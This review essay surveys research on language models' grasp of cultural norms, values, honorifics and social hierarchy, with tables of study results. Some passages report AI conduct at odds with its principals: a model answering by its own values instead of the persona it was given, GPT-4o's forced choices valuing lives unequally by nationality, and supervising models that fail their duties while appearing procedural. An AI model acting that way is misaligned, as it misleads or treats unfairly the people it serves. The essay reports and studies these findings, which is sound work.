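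The models' advantage over individuals also shrank. They beat between 46% and 82% of respondents in the average society, and from 2% to 99% in particular societies. Claude Opus 4.6 did best by this measure but worst at matching the pattern across societies, so beating individuals is a very poor guide to how well a model tells cultures apart.

GPT-5.4 came out about seven months after GPT-5 and did no better. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 reasoned before each answer and GPT-5.4 did not. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so we can't isolate the effect of scale. Still, the result suggests that knowledge of what is socially appropriate doesn't automatically improve with each release.

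The survey's participants were mostly students and were not representative of their countries. But Eriksson and colleagues found that the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full sample, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. The survey's results on questions such as belief in God also matched nationally representative surveys fairly well. The benchmark is probably good enough to show that the models are far off, but not to measure the gap precisely.

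### Rich countries, local languages and the default country

The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. People in these societies also tended to have less unusual norms and to draw sharper distinctions between scenarios, and both of these went with smaller errors. When Eriksson and colleagues took them into account, the link with development disappeared in two models and became weak in the other two. But development and sharp distinctions go together so closely that the data cannot fully separate them, so the models may still have made smaller errors for rich countries because they had read more about them.

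The main test was in English. To see whether this made the models less accurate, Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of it in local languages, covering 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The correlation with the real pattern rose by between 0.04 and 0.12. The differences between societies in the models' answers also grew, most of all for Claude Opus 4.6, from 41% to 82% of their real size.

Claude's correlation, however, rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. A model may also use the rating scale differently in Turkish than in German, which would make Turkey and Germany look more different for reasons unrelated to either country. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. The extra differences that came from using each country's own language matched the survey better in two models, but not in GPT-5 or Claude. The survey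 used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which allows another check. None of the models could reproduce the differences between these two countries, in English or in Arabic.

The researchers also left out the name of the society to see which country a model's answers would resemble by default. Three of the models gave answers most like the ones they had given for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were most like the ones it had given for Australia, with the United States second. But the default answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. When the 90 societies were ranked by how close their survey responses were to the default answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

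Norms also change, and Collins thinks people keep up with them by living among others. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with those between two real surveys in 26 societies. Always guessing that norms had become more permissive would have been right in 56% of the scenarios where norms changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction right in 65% of these scenarios, and the other three models in 46 to 52%. The two surveys had different participants, so some of the measured change may not be real.

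Some of the changes the models estimated correctly involved listening to music on headphones, which became far more common in those years. Without the ten headphone scenarios, only Gemini's estimates clearly correlated with the real changes. People have written a great deal about headphones and phones in public, and presumably much less about whether arguing on a bus has become more acceptable.

### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

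The models' correlations averaged about 0.3 but varied widely between behaviours. GPT-5's correlation with the real pattern was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing. It was 0.12 for both using a mobile phone and bargaining, 0.11 for reading the newspaper and only 0.07 for talking. The other three models had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

Survey participants had also said whether somebody who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly consider it vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. Eriksson and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 tracked cultural differences best for behaviours that people called vulgar. They publicly registered a prediction that the three other models would do the same, and they did. The correlation between vulgarity and accuracy was about 0.5 in each model, even after controlling for how much societies disagreed about each scenario. Inconsiderateness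 made little difference, and models did slightly worse on behaviours that people thought senseless.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in attitudes to vulgar behaviour. Travel writers warn couples not to kiss in the street in conservative countries, and newspapers report arrests for it. Hardly anyone writes about how Peruvians and Danes differ in their views on reading a newspaper at work.

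This finding should interest Denning more than any other in the two studies. If the explanation is right, models do best at what people spell out and worst at what they take for granted, roughly as he would predict. Reporting bias would be especially severe here because a model has to pick up small differences between stories from 90 societies, and few writers have a reason to mention those differences.

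Another possible explanation is that a model knows only how socially conservative each country is. In the survey, Eriksson and colleagues found that societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive in general, and especially about vulgar behaviour. A model with only this rough knowledge could therefore make a decent guess about kissing in a country without having read anything about kissing there, but the knowledge would be much less useful for newspapers. The survey also covered only 15 behaviours, so a few of them, such as kissing and flirting, strongly affect the overall result.

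### How to test the explanation

The most direct test is to examine a model's training text. Most companies keep theirs secret, but the developers of OLMo-7B, a small open model, published it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, used this text to study food and clothing. They had OLMo predict what a neighbour of each of 110 nationalities was probably eating or wearing, then searched the training text for documents that linked each predicted item to the culture. If the link was much stronger for one culture than for the others, they counted the item as something OLMo had learned about that culture.

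The more documents mentioned a culture, the more of its foods and clothes OLMo had learned, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It had learned no distinctive clothing for 65 of the 110 cultures. About 91% of its answers about clothing were generic items, such as jeans and shirts, that it gave for most nationalities. If models also give generic answers about manners, this would help explain why they make societies look so alike.

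Researchers could do the same for norms by counting passages that discuss whether a behaviour is acceptable in a particular country. If Eriksson and colleagues are right, there should be many more such passages about kissing than about newspapers, and vulgarity should no longer predict a model's accuracy once we control for the number of passages. This would be harder than counting mentions of "kimono", because no single search term would find passages about talking too loudly on a bus. Another model would probably have to read and sort the passages.

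An easier test would add new behaviours to the survey, such as taking off shoes indoors and tipping. People write openly about both, and neither is vulgar. If models' accuracy depends on how openly people discuss a behaviour, they should predict quite well how societies differ on these two. If they mainly rely on a country's general conservatism, they should do about as badly as they do on newspapers.

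Researchers could test whether the text *causes* the accuracy, which neither of those tests would show, by training two copies of the same open model further. One copy would get explicit statements about how people in various countries view bargaining or talking on buses. The other would get stories from those countries in which people bargain and talk, with no comment on whether they should. If only the statements helped, Denning would have good evidence that models need people to spell such things out. If the stories helped too, models could learn these differences without anyone stating them, and repeating the experiment with a larger model would show whether size makes them better at it.

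## Whose values do models express, and does size change them?

A value is a broader conviction than a norm. It concerns what matters in general, such as faith, obedience or personal freedom. A model can *describe* a group's values by predicting how its members would answer a question. It can *express* values by favouring one answer when nobody has mentioned a group. It can also *hold* values, in the limited sense that the preferences it states guide what it does elsewhere. (Whether anything matters to a model is a further question.)

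A model that is supposed to describe a group's values can easily express different ones. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) told a model that it had an American background and asked whether it would dislike having drug addicts as neighbours. Most Americans in the survey they used said yes. The model reasoned about empathy and compassion, and answered that it would welcome such neighbours. The instructions also included answering according to its own values, which made this confusion more likely.

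### From survey answers to a distance

Researchers usually measure a model's expressed values by giving it a survey written for people. The best-known is the World Values Survey, which collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues put ten questions from international surveys to several GPT models and placed the results on a map comparing the values of 107 countries. The models consistently leaned towards the self-expression end, where people put tolerance and personal choice ahead of economic and physical security.

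Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a shorter survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Its 24 questions produce scores on six dimensions. The score for individualism, for example, is

35 × (job security − personal time) + 35 × (family's respect − interesting work) + 6.95

Each term in brackets is the average rating of how important that feature of a job is, from 1 (utmost importance) to 5 (very little importance). Suppose the averages are 2 for job security, 1 for personal time, 3 for a job that family and friends respect, and 2 for interesting work. The score is then 35 + 35 + 6.95, or about 77.

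Luther and Brown compare a model with a country by adding up the gaps between the model's six scores and the country's. The table shows this comparison for GPT-5 and Japan, first with no country in the prompt and then with the model told to answer as an average person from Japan. Japan's scores come from Hofstede, and all figures are rounded.

| Dimension | Japan | GPT-5, no country | Gap | GPT-5 as Japanese | Gap |
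|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance (acceptance of unequal power) | 54 | 14 | 40 | 84 | 30 |
| Individualism | 46 | 78 | 32 | −4 | 50 |
| Masculinity (achievement over care) | 95 | 68 | 27 | 22 | 73 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 92 | 30 | 62 | 81 | 11 |
| Long-term orientation | 88 | 36 | 52 | 52 | 36 |
| Indulgence (as opposed to restraint) | 42 | 84 | 42 | −11 | 53 |
| **Total distance** | | | **255** | | **253** |

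Mentioning Japan moved GPT-5's six scores by 359 points in total, yet GPT-5 ended up only about 2.5 points closer to Japan. Its masculinity score moved away from Japan's. Its scores for power distance, individualism and indulgence moved toward Japan's but went far past them. The result looks like a caricature of Japan as hierarchical, collectivist and restrained, which fits Zhou and colleagues' worry that models learn stereotypes.

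### Eight models and six countries

Luther and Brown gave the survey to eight models, 50 times for each version of the prompt. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight came closest to the United States. These included both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which were further from China than from any of the other five countries. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran. Five of Iran's six scores lie between 40 and 60, so a model that leans neither way on most dimensions will land near Iran. The result therefore probably doesn't mean that the two models had picked up Iranian values.

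When the prompt named a country, seven of the eight models gave answers closer to the named countries' values overall. DeepSeek V3.1's total distance across the six countries fell from 1,037 to 792, and GPT-5's fell from 1,174 to 1,006. Llama 3.1 was the exception, with its distance rising from 699 to 962. The models did worst with France. When they answered as French people, all eight gave answers closer to American values than to French ones.

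Newer models don't always match national values better. When the prompt named a country, GPT-4, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, had a total of 668, much better than GPT-5.

These distances are rough, though. The constant in each formula, such as 6.95 for individualism, sets the middle of this study's range of scores to 50, so one extreme set of answers can shift every model relative to the real countries. Small changes in the answers also have large effects. Llama 3.1's individualism score was always either 6.95 or 41.95. It apparently gave nearly the same answers all 50 times, and a one-point change on a single question was enough to move its score by 35 points.

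### Does the wording decide the result?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that many such results depend on how researchers ask the questions. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions and reversed the order of the possible answers. They also compared replies giving only an option's number with replies giving its full text. Neither change affects what a question means, but both changed the models' answers.

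On a scale from 0 to 1, these shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human survey. Reversing options that run from "very important" to "not at all important" could therefore change which country a model's answers are closest to.

Khan and colleagues found the same problem in a less direct test. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked models which applicant they preferred. When models had to explain their choice before giving a rating, the ratings changed considerably, most of all when one letter had a long-term outlook and the other a short-term one.

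The models were also poor at answering as people from particular countries. On average, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.1 times the gap between people in different countries. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.9 times, but one country's real answers were still closer to another's than the models' answers were.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) tested models in 16 languages on 14 political topics and found that the position a model treated as neutral also shifted with the language of the question. The shifts varied by topic and had no detectable link to the values that speakers of each language reported in the World Values Survey. With so few languages, however, the test could have missed a modest link.

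This objection seriously undermines any claim about a model's "nationality" that rests on one version of a questionnaire. But a model that gives unstable survey answers may still have stable tendencies. Researchers can test for them by averaging over many versions of a question and seeing whether a pattern remains.

### Preferences that fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a pattern in 23 models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked the models which of two outcomes they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders so that a model which always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

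One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

Mazeika and colleagues also gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it. They estimated the probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y as

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

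where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the standard normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If x's average is one point higher and both values of σ are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. This formula fitted the choices of more capable models better, and the utilities of those models also resembled one another more closely.

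These results are hard to explain if the models' answers are just noise. But they don't isolate the effect of size, because most of the comparisons measure "scale" by a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rather than by its number of parameters. A model no longer has to be very large to have coherent preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a similar formula correctly predicted 93.6% of new choices by Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, and 93.4% of those by the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

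Critics also doubt that the preferences mean much. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues repeated a simpler version of this experiment and also found that GPT-4o favoured some countries. But when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model might deny such a bias if asked outright, so the neutral answer may just be what post-training taught it to give. The forced choices do seem to follow a pattern, since Khan and colleagues compared the countries in both orders. But a tendency that disappears when the model may decline to choose is weak evidence of a value, just as people's tendency to favour 7 when they have to pick a random number doesn't show that they value 7.

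If a model *holds* certain values, they should also show up outside such questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The most capable models named the option with their highest utility just over 60% of the time. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers to a standard questionnaire with a second measure of the same ten values. The average correlation was only 0.32 before post-training and 0.34 after. A model's survey profile therefore predicts its behavior poorly.

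Coherent answers don't show that a model has acquired a human culture. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that models' answers about cultural identity and national pride followed simpler and more consistent patterns than people's answers did. A model that becomes more coherent could therefore become less like the people whose values it is supposed to represent.

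### The same model before and after post-training

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at several stages of training to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. The model had to predict 10,000 answers from the World Values Survey, covering six questions in 12 countries. For each answer, it received a short description of the respondent, including age, religion and general outlook.

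Ziaei measured how often the model's predictions were exactly right and how widely they varied. A spread of 1 means the predictions varied as much as people's answers did.

| Stage of training | Correct (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 50.3 | 1.22 |
| After training on worked examples | 51.2 | 0.59 |
| After training on preferred replies | 49.7 | 0.64 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 50.6 | 0.60 |

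Training on worked examples halved the spread but raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, and later training stages barely changed the spread or accuracy. A model that always gave the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time.

Ziaei also trained the third row's model on other answers from the survey. Its accuracy rose to 57.9%, but its spread fell to 0.50 overall and 0.11 for Nigeria, which means its answers for Nigerians were nearly all the same. If Nigerians' real answers to a question had a standard deviation of 2 points, the model's would have been about 0.2.

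The model had no chat format before post-training, so it needed a different style of prompt, which may explain some of the change. But *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) also compared models of the same size before and after post-training and found that it greatly reduced the variation in their answers and increased their average bias when they estimated people's views.

Post-training also changes the positions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four models with three to eight billion parameters on one of two popular collections of example conversations, WildChat or Alpaca. They asked the models questions such as whether to stop immigration. WildChat contains real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, and about 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca contains AI-written examples, and 67% of the relevant ones support whatever is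 under discussion.

The models picked up these leanings quickly. Training on WildChat raised the probability that the smallest Llama model would give a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's probability of giving a supportive answer by 15 points. Both collections were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the models acquired these views more or less by accident.

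Bhatia and colleagues found that further training on pairs of replies, one preferred to the other, hardly changed the models' views, because the two replies usually differed in style rather than values. When the researchers wrote pairs that took opposite sides, one common method of training on them shifted the models' views considerably.

Post-training can also exaggerate the majority view in its training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions that divide American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the share of answers from each side. When 70% of the examples gave one side's answer, the models typically took that side on more than 70% of the questions. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

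In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found that post-training can weaken a model's ability to describe other people's values as well as change its own answers. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other side. The models did this well at first but got worse as training continued. In most of the failures, the models could no longer tell which of two answers fitted the other side. Extra training on this task alone restored much of the ability and mostly preserved the models' own leaning. Companies don't train their models on a single value like this, so the effect in ordinary products may be much weaker.

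### What size changes

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) reports a difference between larger and smaller models. The researchers used a method from anthropology that estimates a group's shared answers from how much its members agree. Ten models answered 146 World Values Survey questions as if they were people from ten countries, with six versions of the prompt. The researchers then compared agreement among the models' answers with agreement among people.

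Larger models generally agreed with one another more strongly, especially when they answered for ethnically diverse countries such as Malaysia and Peru. This does not mean that they matched those countries better, because on most topics the models as a group already agreed with one another more than people did. Their shared answer matched people's on only about 30% of the questions about economic values, but on at least 80% of those about religious values.

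Wang and colleagues found gains that grew with size when they helped models work out a country's norms. They showed each model the most common answers to a few survey questions, had it write down the norms behind them, and added those norms to the prompt for new questions. On a scale where 100 means matching the majority's answer every time, the average score over 18 countries rose as follows:

| Parameters | Without norms | With norms | Gain |
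|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 61.22 | 61.66 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion | 64.13 | 65.80 | 1.67 |
| 14 billion | 65.55 | 68.24 | 2.69 |

These are three different kinds of model, however, and the smallest was derived from one specialised in mathematics. Showing the largest model the sample answers without any norms raised its score by 1.66 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger gains to better reasoning, but a model of the same size that did not reason before answering gained 2.30 points and ended with a slightly higher score. Because the measure counts only the majority's answer, a model would also score well by treating all Nigerians as alike.

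A fairer test of size compares models from one family. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared four versions of InternVL3, a model that handles both images and text, ranging from 1 to 38 billion parameters. When attributing values to people, the larger versions did not consistently match survey results better.

**Larger or more capable models tend to have more coherent preferences and to agree more with one another, but none of these studies shows that size alone brings a model's values closer to those of any particular culture.** Denning's claim about scale is therefore better supported for values than for knowledge of customs. His explanation, that the relevant knowledge never reaches the training data, fits the evidence less well. In Ziaei's experiment, the model gave a wide range of answers after pretraining and lost half of that range in post-training,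 with no change in size.

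## Can models handle rank, deference and other relations of power?

Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave Llama 3 the role of a student who arrives at a meeting room with an Iranian professor. The professor points to the bigger, better chair and says, "Please have a seat." The student should decline, because the better chair belongs to the senior person. Llama 3 thanked the professor and bowed slightly, so it had apparently recognized the professor's rank, but it accepted the chair.

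A relation of power involves much more than rank. The student depends on the professor for marks and references. The professor can punish disrespect, and the student has weaker sanctions, such as complaining or changing supervisor. She can also contest her place, perhaps by deliberately taking the good chair. Rank also brings duties. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), a study of models that supervise other models, warns that a supervisor can fail to do its job even while its messages stay fluent and follow procedure.

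In 1959, the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven distinguished five sources of power. *Belief in Authority* (2026) gives models roles based on three of them: formal position (such as a judge), personal respect (a mentor) and expertise (a specialist). It leaves out the power to reward and the power to punish. Rewards such as promotions are hard to offer a model, but rewards and punishments make people depend on those above them.

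Denning and Rousse write in a Communications of the ACM column that people use language to "establish, maintain, and contest social hierarchies." A new manager becomes the boss partly because people start talking to her as the boss. A competent speaker therefore has to fit her words to people's ranks and notice when somebody is using words to change those ranks. Tests of models mostly measure whether they can fit words to ranks that the researchers have set.

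### Senior experts and junior trainees

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) tested whether models form hierarchies among themselves. He drew on expectation states theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed to explain why some members of a group of equals quickly gain more influence than others. According to the theory, people guess how useful each member's contributions will be, often from traits unrelated to the task, such as gender or occupation. They then give the favoured members more chances to speak and more credit for their ideas, which seems to confirm the guess.

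In an experiment Berger and colleagues published in 1972, pairs of Air Force men judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. Each man made a choice, saw his partner's choice, and then made a final one. All the men were enlisted, but the experimenters led some to believe that their partner was an officer. The partner's supposed rank affected how often the men deferred, although rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

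Barkett replaced the men with language models and the rectangles with film reviews. Two models each rated how positive a review was, from 0 to 1. Barkett then told each model the other's status, gave it both ratings and let it revise its own. He counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. In some pairs, he called one model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee".

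| Pair (first and second model) | Status | First model deferred (%) | Second model deferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-nano | First is senior | 24.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First is senior | 37.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Second is senior | 77.1 | 74.1 |

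Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano deferred about equally often when they had equal status, but the titles made their rates differ by 35 percentage points. Barkett's pilot prompts described only the models' credentials and expertise, and the difference was 6 points, which could easily be chance. The later prompts also stated whose judgement should take precedence. Barkett concludes that models respond to explicit statements of authority much as they respond to other instructions, without the deeper social reasoning that makes people sensitive to status.

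Barkett is probably right about the titles. Developers train models to follow instructions, and nothing bad happens to a junior copy that keeps its own answer when a senior copy disagrees. But his contrast between models and people needs more evidence. The men Berger described deferred to a rank that was irrelevant to the task, whereas Barkett tested only titles and credentials that concerned expertise in judging reviews.

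Barkett also concludes that differences in ability matter more than titles, since models deferred much more often in mixed pairs. A simpler explanation is that two different models probably disagree more often than two copies of one model do, and a model can move towards its partner's rating only if the two ratings differ. And GPT-4.1-nano, supposedly the abler model, deferred almost as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo when the two had equal status. The results for mixed pairs suggest that the titles had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while GPT-4.1-nano kept its own ratings when Barkett made it senior.

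Both models are small or old, and larger ones may respond to rank differently. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had models try to persuade each other. Persuaders with higher status succeeded more often in every model tested, but their advantage was smaller in Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5 than in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Whether a smaller advantage is an improvement depends on the situation. A nurse should ignore a surgeon's rank if he is about to operate on the wrong knee, but a recruit needs to understand that the army expects him to defer to a sergeant.

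### One request at four levels

Javanese has about 98 million speakers, who choose among four levels of speech depending on whom they are talking to. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) collects sentences at each level, including four versions of "Bring that orange!"

| Level | Typical listener | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | An equal or someone of lower status | *Nggawaa jeruk kuwi!* |
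| Ngoko Alus | Someone of slightly higher status, informally | *Panjenengan ngampil jeruk kuwi!* |
| Krama | Someone of higher status, or a stranger | *Sampeyan mbekta jeram menika!* |
| Krama Alus | Someone of much higher status | *Panjenengan ngampil jeram menika!* |

A grandmother would typically use Ngoko with her grandchild, who would answer in Krama Alus. Their versions of the request have no words in common. *Jeruk* and *jeram* both mean "orange", and *kuwi* and *menika* both mean "that". The grandchild also uses a more respectful verb and adds a respectful word for "you". Ngoko Alus combines this respect for the listener with the everyday words for "that orange". It would be rude for the grandchild to use her grandmother's version, even though it makes the same request.

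GPT-4o identified the politeness level of only 53.5% of the Javanese sentences and never chose the level called Ngoko Alus. A much smaller model that Farhansyah and colleagues trained on their own collection of sentences got 95.7% right. But a program that looked up words in a dictionary got 88.4% right, so identifying the level takes little social understanding.

Choosing the right level for a conversation is a better test. Farhansyah and colleagues gave seven models 160 situations with two roles, such as teacher and student, and had them write one line for each speaker. GPT-4o used the right level in 43.1% of the opening lines and 60.0% of the replies. However, Ngoko was the right level for 69 of the 160 opening lines (43.1%) and 97 of the replies (60.6%). **A model that spoke Ngoko to everyone, including its grandmother, would have done at least as well as GPT-4o.**

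The other models scored about the same, 41 to 49% on the opening lines, even though five of them had only eight or nine billion parameters. Explaining the levels in the prompt didn't reliably help. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

A small model can adjust its politeness in Japanese, a language with a large amount of written text. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Japanese model on 56 pairs of situations that called for different levels of politeness. The model's preferred wording changed with the situation in 93% of the pairs. Braun wrote the items himself, and preferring one of two given wordings is easier than composing a line, but the result suggests that even a small model can pick up on rank.

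Even the models that researchers use as judges can confuse neighbouring levels of politeness. In *LoCar* (2026), a study of Korean-speaking car assistants, model judges often mixed up two polite forms, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Adding a simple check of word endings raised their agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94.

### Too polite to a younger cousin

Larger models did clearly better in Bangla, which has three words for "you". Speakers use *apni* for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* for peers, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models chose pronouns, titles and family terms for scenes written by native speakers. Guessing would score about 35%. Llama models scored 46% with 8 billion parameters and 63% with 70 billion, though the larger model was also newer. Gemma 3 scored 55% with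 12 billion and 73% with 27 billion. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 81%. The study gives no score for people, but the native speakers who labelled the scenes mostly agreed with one another.

When models chose the wrong pronoun, it was usually too polite. Their mistakes were concentrated in informal settings and in scenes where an older person spoke to a younger one. For example, such a model could address a boss quite well but would be too formal when speaking as an aunt to a younger relative.

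The models in the Javanese study had the opposite problem, using the familiar level, Ngoko, too often. Both groups of researchers suggest that models fall back on whichever level dominates their training text. Javanese text collections are mostly Ngoko, while written Bangla is mostly formal. Neither group tested this explanation by changing the pretraining data, but it would account for the opposite mistakes in the two languages.

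### When a polite answer is wrong

*Taarof*, the Persian ritual of offer and refusal, is harder to recognise because no special word for "you" marks it. Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested five models, which mostly failed when the situation called for taarof but did much better when directness was appropriate (76 to 93%, compared with 90.9% for native speakers). An automatic test rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 41.7% of those replies suited the custom.

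The effect of model size depended on the language. In English, the two models with eight billion parameters came first and second, but in Persian the three larger models scored higher than both. The larger models had apparently learned more about *taarof* than their English replies showed.

The models also treated men and women differently in scenes where the custom did not. GPT-4o replied suitably to 43.6% of women and 30.9% of men. It replied as if it were a man, and in one scene it insisted on paying for a woman's dinner on the grounds that men customarily pay. The custom did call for insisting, but as a ritual between friends, regardless of gender.

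### Whose words reach the training data

If models fall back on the most common way of speaking, it matters who gets to write the text they learn from. In *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) note that English is the first language of about 5% of people but made up 93% of the training data for GPT-3, an early large model. They trace much of this imbalance to power. In many former colonies, English or French is still the language of courts, schools and government, although much of the population doesn't use it. Many languages have no standard written form. Men, city dwellers and people with more education and money are also more likely to have internet access.

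Power also affects how existing text refers to people. To write "She is a doctor" in Hindi, a writer must choose between a respectful and a plain form. Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, used GPT-4o to label such choices in 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Bengali Wikipedia articles. By their ratios, about 82% of the Hindi articles on men used respectful forms, compared with 68% of those on women. The Bengali figures were 88% for men and 85% for women. Malala Yousafzai, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, gets the respectful form in Bengali but not in Hindi.

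Models don't simply copy these habits. When GPT-4o wrote about people without knowing their names, it distinguished less by gender, age and fame than Wikipedia does. But models can still favour a majority. Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh use different words for some relatives, and Sijan and colleagues found that models more often used Muslim terms for Hindu families than Hindu terms for Muslim families.

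Collecting more text from the same sources may not help, because the collection process can favour some speakers. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022) tested programs that identify the language of a text, which developers use to sort material from the web. The most accurate program recognised 83% of its samples of everyday Javanese from central Java but only 55% of those from the east. The test was small, but if these rates are right and people in both regions write the same amount, a collection that kept only the recognised text would be 60% central and 40% eastern, whether it held a million sentences or a billion. A model could still learn more eastern Javanese from the larger collection, but it would learn nothing from a language that nobody writes down.

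Researchers can correct some of this by choosing what to collect. Farhansyah and colleagues took most of their 4,024 sentences from a printed dictionary of speech levels, which they had to scan and correct by hand. Only 35% were Ngoko, and training on this collection let their small model recognise all four levels. *LoraxBench* (2025) gathered formal and casual versions of Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese for the same reason.

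The *taarof* study shows how much the choice of training material matters. Training on a few hundred examples of *taarof* brought Llama 3 close to native speakers and taught it to offer the professor the better chair. But Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text, did slightly worse than the original. Similarly, *TARAZ* found that models with extra Persian training lagged far behind the leading models on Persian culture.

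Collectors still have to decide whose speech to use. A dictionary of Javanese levels describes correct usage, but many Javanese speakers rarely use Krama and some don't understand it. Sijan and colleagues used only standard Bangla, so a model that spoke like someone from Sylhet or Chittagong could lose points for it. Smart and colleagues recommend that developers involve a language's speakers in these decisions and get their consent, since a community may not want a distant company to collect its language.

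## Does training do the work of an upbringing?

A Javanese child learns to speak respectfully to her grandmother long before she can read a dictionary of speech levels, because her relatives talk to her, correct her and laugh at her mistakes. Collins thinks language models go wrong because their training has no equivalent of these early years. He is mainly concerned with how a newcomer enters a society, whereas Denning objects to what text leaves out.

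### How people enter a society

Collins starts from the claim that knowledge belongs to groups more than to individuals. He pictures a society as a cauliflower, whose florets consist of smaller florets. The top level is what nearly everyone in the society can do, such as speak its language and tell clean from dirty. The levels below are narrower groups, such as scientists, then physicists, then the gravitational-wave physicists he spent decades with. Each group has its own tacit knowledge, which people pick up by spending time among its members.

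He divides this process into three stages, though he admits the division is somewhat arbitrary. Primary socialisation happens in the family, where a child learns to speak and acquires moral concepts. Secondary socialisation happens mostly at school and adds written language and some technical ideas. Tertiary socialisation happens in universities, apprenticeships and specialised jobs.

The argument depends mostly on the primary stage. Parents call a rattle a rattle every time. If they called it a dummy one day and a dog the next, the child could never learn to name things, or perhaps even that there is a stable world to name. Collins speculates (his word) that children get the concept of truth this way, and that truth is the first building block of a moral sense. The child can learn this because the few trusted people they hear from agree with one another. He thinks research science works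 similarly, since small teams who know each other well have to agree on what they are looking at before they can discover anything.

A language model gets none of this. In Collins's scheme it starts partway through the secondary stage, with written language, and takes in the whole internet at once. Views that most families would ignore can be very popular online, so how often an opinion appears there is a poor guide to what a society values. He thinks this is why models make things up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One did not seem to exist, and two were other people's books with slightly altered titles.

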